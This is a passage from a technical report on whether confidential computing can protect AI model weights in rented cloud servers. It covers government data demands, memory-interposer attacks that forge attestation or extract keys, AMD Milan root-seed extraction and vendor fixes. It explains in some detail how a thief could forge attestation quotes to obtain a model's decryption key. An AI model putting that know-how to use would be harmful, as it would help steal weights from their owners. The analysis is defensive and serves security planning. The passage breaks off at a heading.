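European law may require a cloud provider to refuse a US order for data. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation, a foreign court's order for personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, although other legal grounds for a transfer may apply. The EU's Data Act covers non-personal data, which would normally include model weights. Since September 2025, it has required cloud providers to take measures against foreign government access that would conflict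 with EU or national law. These rules make it legally riskier to comply with a US order, but they do not make it technically impossible.

France's SecNumCloud certification goes further by limiting non-European shareholders to 24% of the operator individually and 39% together. *Europe built sovereign clouds to escape US control* reports that the scheme has nearly 1,200 technical requirements and promises immunity from foreign laws. The European Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework of October 2025 is a purchasing tool that grades services on legal control, supply chain and other criteria. Neither is a general requirement for companies that rent servers in Europe.

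### Four things a government might demand

What confidential computing can block depends on what the government asks of the provider. The table assumes the customer is outside that government's reach.

| Demand to the provider | Does confidential computing block it? | Do customer-held keys block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stored ciphertext | No, it protects data only during processing | Not the copying, but the files stay unreadable |
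| Keys | It keeps the provider from reading a key inside a sound VM | Yes, if no provider service ever receives the data key |
| A changed release policy | No, the newly approved image passes attestation | Only if the customer also controls the policy, the verifier and the administrators' accounts |
| Altered software | Only if the customer can detect the change and withholds the key | No, if the altered VM still passes attestation |

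Customer-held keys work best against the first two demands. If the company runs its own release service outside the cloud, the provider has only ciphertext to hand over. With an external key store, the provider also briefly holds data keys.

A changed policy is more dangerous because it lets the government use attestation for its own purposes. A provider that runs the verifier or the login system could approve an image that copies the weights. If the company moves the policy to its own premises, the provider can no longer do this.

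A government demand to alter software is the hardest kind to block, because a firmware hash can expose a special build but not a back door in the standard release. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA are also American companies, and if the US government ordered one of them to sign altered firmware, that firmware could defeat the trusted execution environment (TEE) running on top of it.

The CLOUD Act covers data disclosure and does not itself give the government power to order such changes. US authorities have tried to use older law for that purpose. In 2016, the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software that would weaken an iPhone's passcode protection. Apple contested it, and the FBI withdrew after getting into the phone another way, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful.

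### The sovereignty claims

Providers offer technical and organisational barriers to government access. AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026, with European staff, locally incorporated companies and infrastructure separate from its other regions. Microsoft lets European customers keep encryption keys outside its systems and says its staff cannot access keys in Managed HSM. These measures reduce how many people could carry out a government order, and external keys can leave the provider with no readable data to disclose.

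Using a US provider's European cloud region still involves its American parent company. In June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Microsoft France's legal director, under oath, to guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French approval. He said he could not, but added that it had never happened.

Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, takes a similar view. Its spokeswoman told *The Register* that confidential computing "alone cannot satisfy the requirements for digital sovereignty". Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues quote her in support of their findings on attested TLS, but she was making the broader point that customers still depend on other services, such as identity and key management.

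Sardar (2026) objects that Europe would still be trusting chip makers outside its borders. This applies even to SecNumCloud-certified clouds. A French operator can hold the keys, refuse a US order for data and run the release policy under French law, but most such operators still buy their processors from Intel or AMD.

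## Attacks by someone with physical access to the server

Data centre operators employ people who can open the servers. Data travels from a server's removable memory modules to its processor over exposed connections on the circuit board. Confidential computing encrypts this data, but researchers have defeated AMD's or Intel's protection of it in five attacks since 2024, each using equipment that cost no more than about $1,000.

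Four of the five attacks use an *interposer*, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module to observe or alter the traffic. The attacks exploit two weaknesses that the vendors accepted when they extended confidential computing to whole servers.

### Repeating ciphertext and missing freshness

Server processors encrypt memory with a method called AES-XTS, whose output depends on three things:

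ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

Including the address in the formula makes the same data encrypt differently at different addresses. But nothing in the formula changes over time, so writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext. This is called *deterministic encryption*. An attacker who can get known values written to an address can build a dictionary of the ciphertext for each value.

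A dictionary works only for data with few possible values. Model weights have too many combinations to list, but cryptographic software often handles a secret key a few bits at a time, and four bits have only 16 possible values.

The other weakness is the lack of *freshness*, the guarantee that memory holds the latest value written to it. If an attacker restores an old ciphertext to its original address, the processor decrypts it without detecting the change. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares such memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates. AMD's table of page owners stops the hypervisor from using the processor to put old data back, but it can't stop a board attached to the memory from doing so.

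Intel's original SGX, for desktop and laptop processors, guarded against attackers who tried to recognize repeated data from its ciphertext or restore old data. It used a counter that changed with every write, so the ciphertext changed even if the data didn't. It protected the counters with a *Merkle tree*, in which each node authenticates several nodes below it. The processor kept the top node on the chip, so an attacker who restored old data in memory couldn't restore the top node to match.

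The tree gets larger and slower to check as memory grows. In a simplified version, each 64-byte node covers eight blocks of the same size below it, so the whole tree takes up about a seventh as much space as the data. For 128 megabytes of data, the tree takes up 18 megabytes and has 7 levels. For 512 gigabytes, it takes up 73 gigabytes and has 11 levels, and the processor can keep only a small part of it in its on-chip cache. Many reads would then need extra memory accesses to check the tree.

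According to *SecScale* (2024), a proposal for a stronger server design, these overheads limited the original SGX to 128–256 megabytes of protected memory. Intel dropped the tree for servers and raised the limit to 512 gigabytes, which makes room for a 400-gigabyte model.

The trade-off was public by 2020. A draft of the Linux kernel's documentation, quoted by Dr. Greg (2020) in *Document SGX micro architecture and kernel internals*, stated that the change gave up integrity and replay protection, and that exploiting this would require an interposer. Such equipment seemed expensive. Later researchers cite a cost of about $170,000 for *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, in which Lee, Jung and colleagues spied on an enclave's memory access patterns.

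### From BadRAM to Battering RAM

In all five attacks, the attacker also controls the server's host software, a possibility the vendors' threat models already include. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory, and Scalable SGX is the server version of SGX.

| Attack | Memory | Equipment | Physical access | Systems broken | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM, 2024 | Modules with a rewritable configuration chip | About $10 | Once, to a memory module | SEV-SNP | Forged attestation |
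| WireTap, 2025 | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Interposer and recording equipment attached | Scalable SGX | Attestation key extracted |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | DDR4 | Under $50 | Brief, to fit an interposer | Scalable SGX, SEV-SNP | Enclave memory read and changed; AMD attestation forged |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Interposer and recording equipment attached | Scalable SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Intel attestation keys and secrets inside AMD VMs extracted |
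| DDRop, 2026 | DDR5 | $159 | Brief, to fit an interposer | Scalable SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Protected memory altered; TDX attestation forged |

The BadRAM attack works without an interposer. Each memory module has a small chip that reports the module's capacity to the computer. In *BadRAM* (2025), De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues made a module overstate its capacity, so that two addresses led to the same memory cell. An attacker could then use the second address to reach memory that the processor guarded only at the first. Security Boulevard's *AMD Chip VM Memory Protections Broken by BadRAM* (2024) adds that some manufacturers leave the configuration chip unlocked, partly to support coloured lights on gaming memory. On those modules, an attacker with full software privileges could carry out the attack without physical access.

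Intel's TDX and Scalable SGX already checked for duplicate addresses at start-up. AMD has since added a similar check.

WireTap exploited deterministic encryption. Its interposer only recorded traffic, and the researchers used a dictionary to recover the key that Intel's quoting enclave uses to sign attestation quotes. With that key, they could forge quotes that a verifier could not distinguish from real ones.

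Battering RAM created duplicate addresses after the start-up checks prompted by BadRAM had finished. On AMD, the researchers saved the encrypted measurement of a genuine VM and put it back while a VM with a back door was launching. The secure processor then attested that the back-doored VM was genuine (Keysight, *Security Highlight*, 2025). KU Leuven, the Belgian university that led the work, says the attack leaves no trace.

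On 28 October 2025, AMD and Intel published their responses to an attack that affected both DDR5 machines and TDX. Six days earlier, Keysight, which makes electronic test equipment, had noted that WireTap and Battering RAM did not directly affect either.

### TEE.fail

For *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built their interposer from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. It monitored only one of the server's memory channels, so they modified the host's operating system to place the data they wanted on that channel.

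Their main target was Intel's Provisioning Certification Key, the key on each server that certifies the quoting enclave's attestation key. It makes signatures with ECDSA, and each signature uses a fresh secret number k. The signature contains a value s that satisfies

s = (h + r·d) / k

Here d is the private key, h is a hash of the signed message, and r is another public part of the signature. (The arithmetic is modulo a known prime.) Anyone who learns k can therefore calculate the private key:

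d = (s·k − h) / r

The signing software processed k a few bits at a time, using each group of bits to choose an entry from a table in memory. Because identical entries had identical ciphertexts, the researchers could recognise which entry the software read and so learn those bits of k from a single signature.

The server was fully patched, and Intel's attestation system rated it "UpToDate". Chuang and colleagues used the server's key to certify their own attestation keys, and signed quotes for software running without protection.

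The stolen key also undermined GPU attestation. The researchers presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own. Two applications, a host for programming notebooks and an interface to a language model, passed NVIDIA's check while running outside any TEE. The attack worked without breaking a GPU because the forged processor report hid the fact that the attested GPU was in another machine.

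On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, running inside a confidential VM. The processor had a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but that feature does not stop an interposer from reading the ciphertext. The attack worked even though OpenSSL's code was constant-time, the defence AMD recommends against many side channels.

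This does not amount to extracting AMD's own attestation key. AMD signs reports in a separate secure processor, while Sakurai points out that Intel's attestation keys are in main memory, where the attack can reach them. But a thief may need only a secret inside the VM. In a test on Secret Network, a blockchain service that used SGX, Chuang and colleagues took one node's key-exchange key and used it to obtain the master key shared by the whole network. The company in the example also gives many machines the same secret, the key to the weights.

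### DDRop

TEE.fail could only read traffic on the memory bus, and its second-hand equipment required the bus to run more slowly, which a careful operator might notice. DDRop's interposer runs at full DDR5 speed and can interfere with the traffic. Its parts cost $159, not counting development or assembly. After a brief visit to install it, the attacker works entirely through software.

The board makes a memory module discard a write and keeps the processor from detecting this. The old value stays in place, and the processor later accepts it as current because there is no freshness check.

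De Meulemeester and colleagues used this technique against the page tables of TDX, the encrypted records of which memory belongs to which VM. Intel's trusted firmware clears each new table by writing empty entries. DDRop discarded those writes, so entries the attacker had prepared earlier stayed in place. The attacker's VM could then reach any physical address in the server.

The consequences depend on how the operator has configured TDX. The default mode, *logical integrity*, marks which memory belongs to protected VMs but does not check the data cryptographically. An optional mode, *cryptographic integrity*, also stores a check value for each small block of memory.

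| What the attacker can do on TDX | Default mode | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Read another VM's memory | Yes | No |
| Switch another VM into debug mode | Yes | No |
| Forge the launch measurement of the attacker's own VM | Yes | Yes |

In debug mode, the hypervisor can read a VM's memory unencrypted. The researchers could not set the debug flag directly, because the victim's settings use a different encryption key. Overwriting those settings produced random values, so each attempt had a 50% chance of turning the flag on. The researchers copied the victim's memory and then restored the original settings, so the VM's attestation status looked unchanged.

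An attacker can forge a measurement in either mode because the attacker's VM and its settings are encrypted with the same key. An intruder in Frankfurt could start a VM designed to copy out the weights, replace its measurement with that of the company's software, and request a report. Intel's firmware would issue a valid report, and the key management service would release the model's key.

The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports the researchers' claim that DDRop was the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. DDRop can also interfere with VMs on AMD's SEV-SNP, but the forged attestation was demonstrated on TDX.

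### The vendors' reply

AMD declined to fix Battering RAM or TEE.fail because its threat model excludes physical attacks, and Intel took the same position. Responding to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) stated that its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality, and no integrity or replay protection, against an attacker with physical access. It said it had made this clear in its 2021 paper *Supporting Intel(r) SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, and it did not plan to give the flaws CVE numbers, which security teams use to track vulnerabilities. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) kept that position and named the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as the DDR5 platforms concerned.

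The same response dismissed a potential attack, reported by the security company Fortanix, that would have needed an interposer able to replay old data. Less than a year later, DDRop achieved much the same effect by keeping old data in place.

The vendors documented these limits and cannot repair existing chips. Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the memory encryption engine, according to Chuang and colleagues. But excluding physical attacks conflicts with a main reason for buying the product. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a description of TEEs as separating who runs a chip from who secures it. If the chip is secure only while its operator guards it, the customer depends on the operator both to run the chip and to secure it.

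### Guarded data centres

An attacker in a commercial data centre would have to find the right server, open it and fit a board without anyone noticing, and also take over the host software. When TEE.fail became public, The Hacker News reported no evidence of its use outside research. Some of the systems that Chuang and colleagues broke were unusually exposed because they belonged to blockchain networks that let strangers join with their own hardware. An ordinary criminal is unlikely to physically attack the servers that a company rents from a large provider.

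The argument is much weaker for people who are supposed to have access. A technician replacing a faulty memory module has a good reason to open a server. De Meulemeester and colleagues also list access by system administrators and contractors, tampering in transit, and access compelled by law enforcement. A government that seizes a server, or orders a provider to admit its agents, does not need to get past the guards. The equipment costs almost nothing compared with the $10 million that RAND assumes for an SL4 attacker, so the difficulty is getting access.

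Guards also protect only the machines inside the building. A thief who wants an attestation key can buy a server.

### One stolen key and three regions

Suppose the company uses Intel servers in all three regions, and its policy accepts any up-to-date Intel chip that reports the right measurement. A thief buys a server of the same generation, extracts its provisioning key as in TEE.fail, and forges a quote. The thief can learn the expected measurement from any genuine quote the company's servers send to customers. The thief puts a hash of their own public key in the forged quote, and the key service in Frankfurt encrypts the model's key with that public key, so the thief can decrypt it.

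The thief also needs the encrypted weights, a network path to the key service, and any login the service requires. These obstacles could stop an outsider, but someone working for the cloud provider might overcome them all, and the company adopted confidential computing to protect the weights from such insiders.

If all three regions use the same policy, the forged quote will pass in every region, even if each region has its own data key. A stricter measurement policy does not help, because the thief can write the required values into the quote.

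Firmware updates offer little protection. An update gives the chip a new provisioning key but doesn't change the memory encryption, so an attacker who bought the server can extract the new key too. Intel could revoke the server's certificate if someone identified the server, but a forged attestation quote passes verification, so the verifier can't tell from it that the key has leaked.

How many chips the policy accepts therefore matters a great deal. Suppose that thieves have a one-in-a-million chance each year of extracting any particular chip's key, independently of the others. This rate is only an illustration. If the policy accepts a million chips, the chance that at least one usable key leaks is

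1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 = 63%

If it accepts only the company's 300 servers, the chance is 0.03%. The real difference is probably larger, because thieves would concentrate on machines they could buy or borrow.

AMD is somewhat better off because none of the five attacks extracted its attestation key. BadRAM and Battering RAM instead made a tampered AMD machine issue a false report about its own VM. Requiring a VLEK would stop an attacker from doing this on a machine at home.

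### Defences and their costs

Restoring per-write counters and a Merkle tree would address both weaknesses. According to *Rogue Memory*, the BadRAM researchers' website, the protection in the original SGX almost entirely removes the risk from BadRAM. Restoring it would require new processors and would slow access to large memories. Memory built into the processor's package would leave no accessible connection for an interposer, but it limits a server's memory capacity and makes upgrades harder.

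Intel's cryptographic integrity mode is available on fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores. According to Intel (2026), it stores a 28-bit check value for each cache line, which is usually 64 bytes. A random alteration would have about a 1 in 268 million chance of passing the check. The mode blocks DDRop's attacks on other VMs and gives extra protection against duplicate addresses. But it does not provide freshness, because an old block still passes with its old check value, and it does not hide repeated ciphertexts from a passive interposer. The company should ask for the mode but not treat it as a solution.

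Programmers can also randomise how their software stores secrets, so that equal values no longer look equal in memory. TEE.fail recommends such measures, though The Hacker News says they are likely to be expensive. The company could protect its own software this way, but not Intel's signing enclaves.

Tamper detection instead erases secrets when someone opens the equipment. HSMs already do this to some extent, and RAND wants tamper-proof enclosures for the machines that hold weights. AMD is adding tamper resistance to its Versal Gen 2 chips (Amir, 2026, *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*), but these are not the server processors that run SEV-SNP. An ordinary server is harder to seal than an HSM because technicians need to replace its parts. Every repair would shut down the workload, and someone trustworthy would have to inspect the machine before it received keys again.

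Until the hardware changes, the most practical defence is to accept quotes only from chips listed as being in guarded buildings. The key service would then reject a forged quote from a server the thief had bought, because its chip would not be on the list. Intel similarly advises platform owners to use certificates to identify the machines they control. TEE Anchor and Proof of Cloud automate the check, and some blockchain services began adopting similar methods after TEE.fail.

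The company has to keep such a list current as the provider replaces servers, or new machines will not receive keys. It should also compare its log of key releases with the servers it started, since an unexplained release may be the only sign of a forged report. The list does not protect against someone fitting an interposer to a server already on it. To prevent that, the company depends on the provider's guards, repair procedures and hardware deliveries.

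## Firmware flaws and the extraction of root secrets

A flaw in a processor's firmware can let an attacker defeat a server's protection without opening the server. Chip makers can usually fix such flaws with an update, and a verifier can then require the new version. In May 2026, however, Shen and Qin showed that software alone can extract the root seed from AMD's first SEV-SNP chips, and an update cannot make a stolen seed secret again.

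### The code beneath a confidential VM

A confidential VM on an AMD server depends on four layers of code. Shen and Qin describe them for Milan, the third generation of AMD's EPYC server processors and the first to support SEV-SNP. Genoa and Turin are the fourth and fifth generations.

| Layer | Location | Who can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM | The secure processor's silicon | Nobody |
| Bootloader | A flash chip on the motherboard | Whoever controls the flash chip, using a version that AMD signed |
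| SEV firmware, which manages confidential VMs | The flash chip, or loaded into a running server | Whoever controls the flash chip or the host, using a version that AMD signed |
| Microcode, which controls how the main cores carry out instructions | The flash chip, or loaded into a running server | Whoever controls the flash chip or the host, using a version that AMD signed |

Usually, AMD writes and signs a fix for one of the replaceable layers, the server's manufacturer packages it in an update to the BIOS (the server's start-up software), and the cloud provider installs it. The company in the example can't install anything at this level, so it can only withhold the model's key until the provider has installed the fix.

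Nobody can patch the boot ROM, because it is part of the silicon. AMD can sometimes compensate for a ROM flaw in a later layer. But the boot ROM runs first and controls which bootloader runs next, and on Milan it still accepts old bootloaders with known flaws. AMD relies on the hash chain to make such downgrades harmless. An old bootloader receives only an old secret, and a verifier can reject reports signed with it.

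### Recovering the root seed on Milan

Shen and Qin assumed an attacker who controls the host's software and can rewrite the flash chip, which may be possible remotely through the server's management controller. AMD's threat model already includes such an attacker. Some cloud administrators and anyone who owns a Milan server have this access.

The attack chains two flaws. The first, which the researchers call MilanLaunchy, is in how the boot ROM checks encrypted firmware. On Milan, AMD's signature covers the encrypted code but not the decrypted code, so an attacker who interferes with the decryption can change what runs without invalidating the signature. Shen and Qin used this to run their own code on the secure processor while the server booted normally.

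AMD had disclosed this flaw in 2021, with few details. It stopped distributing encrypted firmware for Milan and raised the bootloader's version number. An attacker can still downgrade any Milan server and exploit the flaw, but then gets only the secret for the lowest version. Up to this point, AMD's design works as intended.

The second flaw, BadFuse, removes that limit. The chip blocks firmware from reading the fuses that hold the root seed but not from writing to them. Shen and Qin found two independent ways to use this to recover the seed. In one, the chip comes to accept a signing key that isn't AMD's, and the boot ROM then gives the attacker's firmware the secret for version 255, which is the top of the chain and the root seed itself.

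A thief with the seed can hash it down to the secret for any version, including versions that AMD has not released. If the company raises its minimum version, the thief signs the next forged report with the key for the new minimum. The thief no longer needs the server either, and AMD cannot change the seed. Both methods permanently alter the chip's fuses, so a provider that examined the chip might notice. A remote verifier would see only a valid signature. (These last two points are inferences from how the methods work.)

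The researchers tested the attack on one Milan model, the EPYC 7413, and published their code. Genoa and Turin also check a hash of the decrypted firmware, which closes the first flaw. Their fuses could still be at risk, since an attacker might find another way to run code on the secure processor.

Shen and Qin cite a 2021 study in which Buhren, Jacob and colleagues had already extracted the seeds of chips from AMD's first three Zen designs, including Milan, by disturbing the processor's supply voltage to bypass a signature check. That attack generally requires opening the server, so AMD's threat model excludes it. The 2026 attack needs no physical access, so the exclusion does not apply to it.

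### AMD's reply

Shen and Qin reported MilanLaunchy to AMD on 6 January 2026. AMD asked them to keep it confidential until 12 May because it also affected some workstation processors. They reported BadFuse on 8 April. On 29 April, AMD replied that its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary", because the attacker must first use MilanLaunchy, which relies on a vulnerability that was already public.

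AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), published on 12 May, likewise classes the first flaw as a legacy attack that is not possible on Milan firmware from version 1.0.0.3 onwards. This is true while a server stays on the newer firmware, but the attacker controls the server and can reinstall the old version. AMD's 2021 fix made downgrades harmless only as long as the seed stayed secret, so AMD's reply relies on the protection that BadFuse defeats.

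Shen and Qin propose write-protecting the fuses and removing the option to install another signing key. They also suggest deriving the signing key from the firmware's actual contents, as NVIDIA's GPUs do. Newer AMD firmware could then no longer reproduce the keys of older versions. These changes are mainly for future chips.

### One seed and a shared VLEK

The damage from a stolen seed depends on which keys and chips the company's policy accepts.

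| Policy | A thief who bought a Milan server | A thief who controlled one of the provider's Milan servers |
|---|---|---|
| VCEK from any AMD chip with recent firmware | Can forge reports | Can forge reports |
| VCEK from listed chips only | Cannot | Can impersonate that server |
| The provider's VLEK | Cannot | Can probably impersonate any of the provider's Milan servers |
| No Milan chips | Cannot | Cannot |

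The VLEK row is an inference. AMD sends each server its VLEK in a package that only that server's chip can open, and Shen and Qin note that the security of this delivery depends on the VCEK. Someone who knows the chip's root seed could therefore presumably derive the key that opens the package. They would also need the package, which an intruder who controls the host could copy because the provider's host software loads it.

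Suppose this happens to one Milan server in Singapore. If the provider has enrolled its regions with AMD under one identity, the thief could sign reports that pass for a Milan server in Frankfurt or Virginia. A firmware update would help only partly, because the thief could also open the new package it requires if they managed to copy it from the same server. To lock the thief out, the provider would have to work out which chip had leaked and stop requesting packages for it.

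The damage should be limited to Milan, because AMD uses a different VLEK seed for each product line. AMD could presumably give the provider a new seed, but verifiers would then need a way to reject certificates for the old one.

### Attacks on AMD that leave the seed alone

Researchers have also published several software attacks that updates can fix.

| Attack | What it broke | EPYC generations affected | Fix | Can a verifier recognise a fixed server? |
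|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntrySign | The signature check on microcode | First to fifth | Microcode, mostly from December 2024 | Yes |
| StackWarp | The stack pointer of a running VM | Milan, Genoa, Turin | Microcode, July 2025 | Yes, except on the Siena variant |
| Fabricked | The routing of the secure processor's memory traffic | Milan, Genoa and Turin received fixes | Platform firmware, November and December 2025 | Yes |
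| Mior | The routing of the secure processor's memory traffic | Turin; possibly Milan and Genoa | SEV firmware, August 2026; platform firmware planned for December | Only if AMD raised a version number or added a flag |
| Skyfall | Isolation of data left in a processor cache | EPYC server processors | Microcode, August 2026; platform firmware planned for November | Only if AMD raised a version number or added a flag |

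Google researchers found EntrySign, a flaw in how AMD processors check microcode signatures. It let an attacker with administrator rights on the host load malicious microcode and so break a VM's confidentiality and integrity. According to AMD, the faulty check is in the processor's ROM, so AMD could not correct it. AMD issued microcode that helps prevent later malicious loading. It also updated the SEV firmware on some platforms so that the attestation report shows the fix.

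**Fabricked** attacks SEV-SNP while the server is switching it on. The secure processor must then fill in the table that records who owns each page of memory. Its writes travel over Infinity Fabric, the network inside AMD's processors, and the host can influence how that network routes them. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) diverted these writes, so the secure processor finished starting up without setting the protections properly. They could then read and change a VM's memory and forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports a success rate of 100%.

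AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists the version numbers that show a server has the fix. It describes the flaw as affecting "some Zen 5-based products" (Zen 5 is the design used in Turin), but also lists fixes for Milan and Genoa.

*Mior* (2026) describes reaching the same table by diverting the secure processor's traffic to a device that the attacker controls. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, and a device such as a graphics card, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). An AI server already contains several graphics cards. The researchers used the secure processor's own debug commands to read and write the memory of a VM that had debugging disabled, and succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. They also made a malicious VM's reports describe a harmless image.

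Mior worked on firmware from before and after the Fabricked fix, and with AMD's option for hiding encrypted memory from the hypervisor turned on. The researchers tested one Turin chip. They consider Milan and Genoa potentially affected but could not change the BIOS on those machines.

In a report forged through Fabricked or Mior, the secure processor signs a false measurement. Unlike a report made with a stolen seed, this one is signed with the key for the firmware the processor is running, so a verifier that requires a patched version will reject it.

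**StackWarp** targets a running VM. A malicious hypervisor changes an undocumented processor setting to corrupt the VM's stack pointer, which marks where a program keeps its working data. The hypervisor's code must run on the other hardware thread of the VM's core. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* rates the flaw 3.2 out of 10 on one scale and 4.6 on another. Yet according to The Hacker News (2026), the attack can recover an RSA-2048 private key from a single faulty signature, bypass a login password and run code in the VM's kernel. The company shouldn't use such scores to decide which fixes its policy requires.

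**Skyfall** only reads data. A processor uses a short hash of a value's address to predict where in its cache to find the value, and two addresses can have the same hash. *SKYFALL* reports that AMD's fixes for an earlier set of leaks left gaps that let privileged software recover data from confidential VMs. The team, from ETH Zurich and Google, recovered a disk-encryption key from a test VM they had altered to pause while the key was in the processor's registers. The Hacker News reports that a real attacker could instead step through the VM until the key appeared there. The result matters here because the company's data key is also a short secret that the VM has to use.

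### Intel and NVIDIA

Intel has had similar problems. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Intel disclosed critical flaws in its TDX software in November 2026. Intel and AMD published more than 50 advisories that month, covering over 200 vulnerabilities, and some fixes were still pending or unavailable. Google had published a bulletin on TDX firmware flaws three months earlier.

Another 2026 result, TDXRay, may matter more for the German hospital. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, this attack reconstructed users' prompts word for word from a TDX VM without breaking any encryption. It monitored the memory accesses of the *tokenizer*, the program that splits text into the pieces a language model processes. Each piece produces a different access pattern. If the tokenizer runs on the main processor, encrypting the GPU and its link does not stop the leak. The company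 could rewrite the tokenizer so that its memory accesses do not depend on the text, though this would slow it down.

Intel has also lost a root secret that it can't replace. In March 2026, a researcher named Ermolov extracted the SGX Global Wrapping Key from the fuses of Gemini Lake, a line of low-power processors for small computers. Those chips do not run TDX, so the extraction does not compromise Intel's servers. But it shows that Intel has had the same weakness Shen and Qin found at AMD, a permanent secret in fuses that the surrounding code failed to protect.

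The main published result against NVIDIA's confidential GPUs is still from TEE.fail, in which Chuang and colleagues used a borrowed GPU attestation report without attacking the GPU's own firmware. Few flaws in that firmware have been published, but this is weak evidence that few exist, because much of the code is closed source.

### Two readings of the record

The blog Unmitigated Risk supports confidential computing but argues that its problems are structural, not merely bugs in the implementations. Intel designed SGX to protect films and similar content on desktop computers, and the industry then moved it to clouds, where many customers and a possibly hostile operator share the hardware. AMD designed SEV-SNP and Intel designed TDX for the cloud, but their VMs still share caches and other parts of the processor with the hypervisor.

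The attacks on AMD's start-up procedure are good evidence for this view. *RMPocalypse*, published in October 2025, showed that overwriting 8 bytes at the right moment compromised the whole ownership table. Fabricked followed in April 2026 and Mior in November. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes another attack, which makes the secure processor write values the attacker chose. RMPocalypse used a brief gap in the table's protection during start-up, while Fabricked, Mior and BREAKFAST rely on the host's influence over how the secure processor reaches memory. AMD has fixed individual flaws, but more will probably appear as long as the secure processor depends on settings the host controls.

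There is also evidence of improvement. AMD released its main Fabricked fixes four months before publishing its bulletin, and standalone StackWarp microcode six months before. Its attestation reports now include flags showing that particular fixes are active. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) announces fixes for another attack that Shen reported, even though the attack requires physical access and so falls outside AMD's threat model.

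Cloud providers and chip makers also look for flaws together. Google and AMD found several vulnerabilities in an early joint audit of the secure processor's firmware, and Google has reviewed Intel's TDX module. AMD published part of its firmware source in 2023, which helped an outside researcher, Dohrmann, find more. In February, AMD (2026) disclosed flaws from internal and third-party audits, including one in an on-chip debug interface that it rated 8.7 out of 10. AMD's *Stale Translation Lookaside Buffer (TLB) Entry Vulnerability* describes an internally reported bug that could let a VM reuse another VM's memory translations.

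The number of known flaws does not show whether a product is becoming more secure, because closer review finds more flaws even as the product improves. Tracking whether a class of flaw persists across chip generations is more informative. Milan's firmware-decryption flaw is gone from Genoa and Turin, but attacks on memory routing have continued on AMD's newest chips despite several fixes.

Joint reviews are also less useful for parts that outsiders cannot study. AMD does not document how it protects the root seed, so Shen and Qin had to work it out by reverse engineering.

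Vendors and researchers don't always agree on how severe a flaw is. *Staleus (2026)* claims that its attack gives a malicious hypervisor full read and write access to an attested VM by making the secure processor read outdated memory. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes a possible loss of integrity that depends on precise timing, and rates it 4.0 out of 10. AMD released fixes for Genoa and Turin in late 2025 but lists no version number that a verifier could use to recognise them.

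On balance, disclosure works well against attackers who rely on published flaws, provided the company enforces the fixes, but much less well against a state that finds its own. A few academics at one university found most of the routing attacks. The attacker RAND describes for SL5 has far more people and money, and no reason to report the flaws it finds to AMD.

### What the company can do

The most effective routine measure is to set a minimum version for each component. These are the values that AMD lists for the Fabricked and StackWarp fixes, in hexadecimal:

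| Chips | Minimum SEV firmware version | Minimum microcode version |
|---|---|---|
| Milan | 1D, plus a mitigation flag | DE |
| Milan-X | 1D, plus a mitigation flag | 47 |
| Genoa | 1C | 56 |
| Genoa-X | 1C | 51 |
| Turin | 5 | 51 |
| Turin Dense | 5 | 4E |

Using the same minimum microcode version for all chips could let vulnerable servers pass. For example, a Milan server with microcode DB has the fix for EntrySign but not for StackWarp, yet it would pass if the company applied the Milan-X minimum of 47 to every server, because DB is the larger number. The company would also have to raise the minimums once it knows which versions fix Mior and Skyfall.

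Requiring a minimum version does not solve the problem for Milan itself. The company should change its release policy to reject Milan chips for its most valuable model. If it only stops renting Milan servers, a thief can still buy one and forge a report. The change is simple because Milan's certificates lead to Milan's own AMD root key, and the verifier can stop trusting that root. If earlier policies accepted Milan, the company should also check its past key releases for any it cannot explain.

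A more ambitious defence is to require evidence from two vendors' hardware. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance per year of being able to forge AMD's evidence and an independent 1% chance of being able to forge Intel's. A service that accepts either one has a 1.99% chance per year of being exposed, while a service that requires both has a 0.01% chance.

This is hard to achieve for the weights, because the server that decrypts them has a main processor from one vendor. The company could split the data key between two brokers, one in an AMD TEE and one in an Intel TEE, so that a flaw in one broker's TEE would expose only half of the key. But both brokers would check the same report from the server requesting the key, so if that server has an AMD processor, a good enough forgery of its AMD report would get both halves released.

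The GPU could provide a second, independent check because it comes from a different vendor. It would have to receive part of the key directly, in a form that the main processor could not decrypt. NVIDIA's current design does not do this, because the processor's TEE handles the unencrypted weights before the GPU receives them.

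## Supply-chain compromise and public logs of released software

The checks described so far assume that the hardware and software were free of tampering when they left their makers. The server in Frankfurt passed through many companies before the provider switched it on, and an intruder or a dishonest employee at any of them could have tampered with it. Attestation detects only some of this tampering.

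### From chip design to running model

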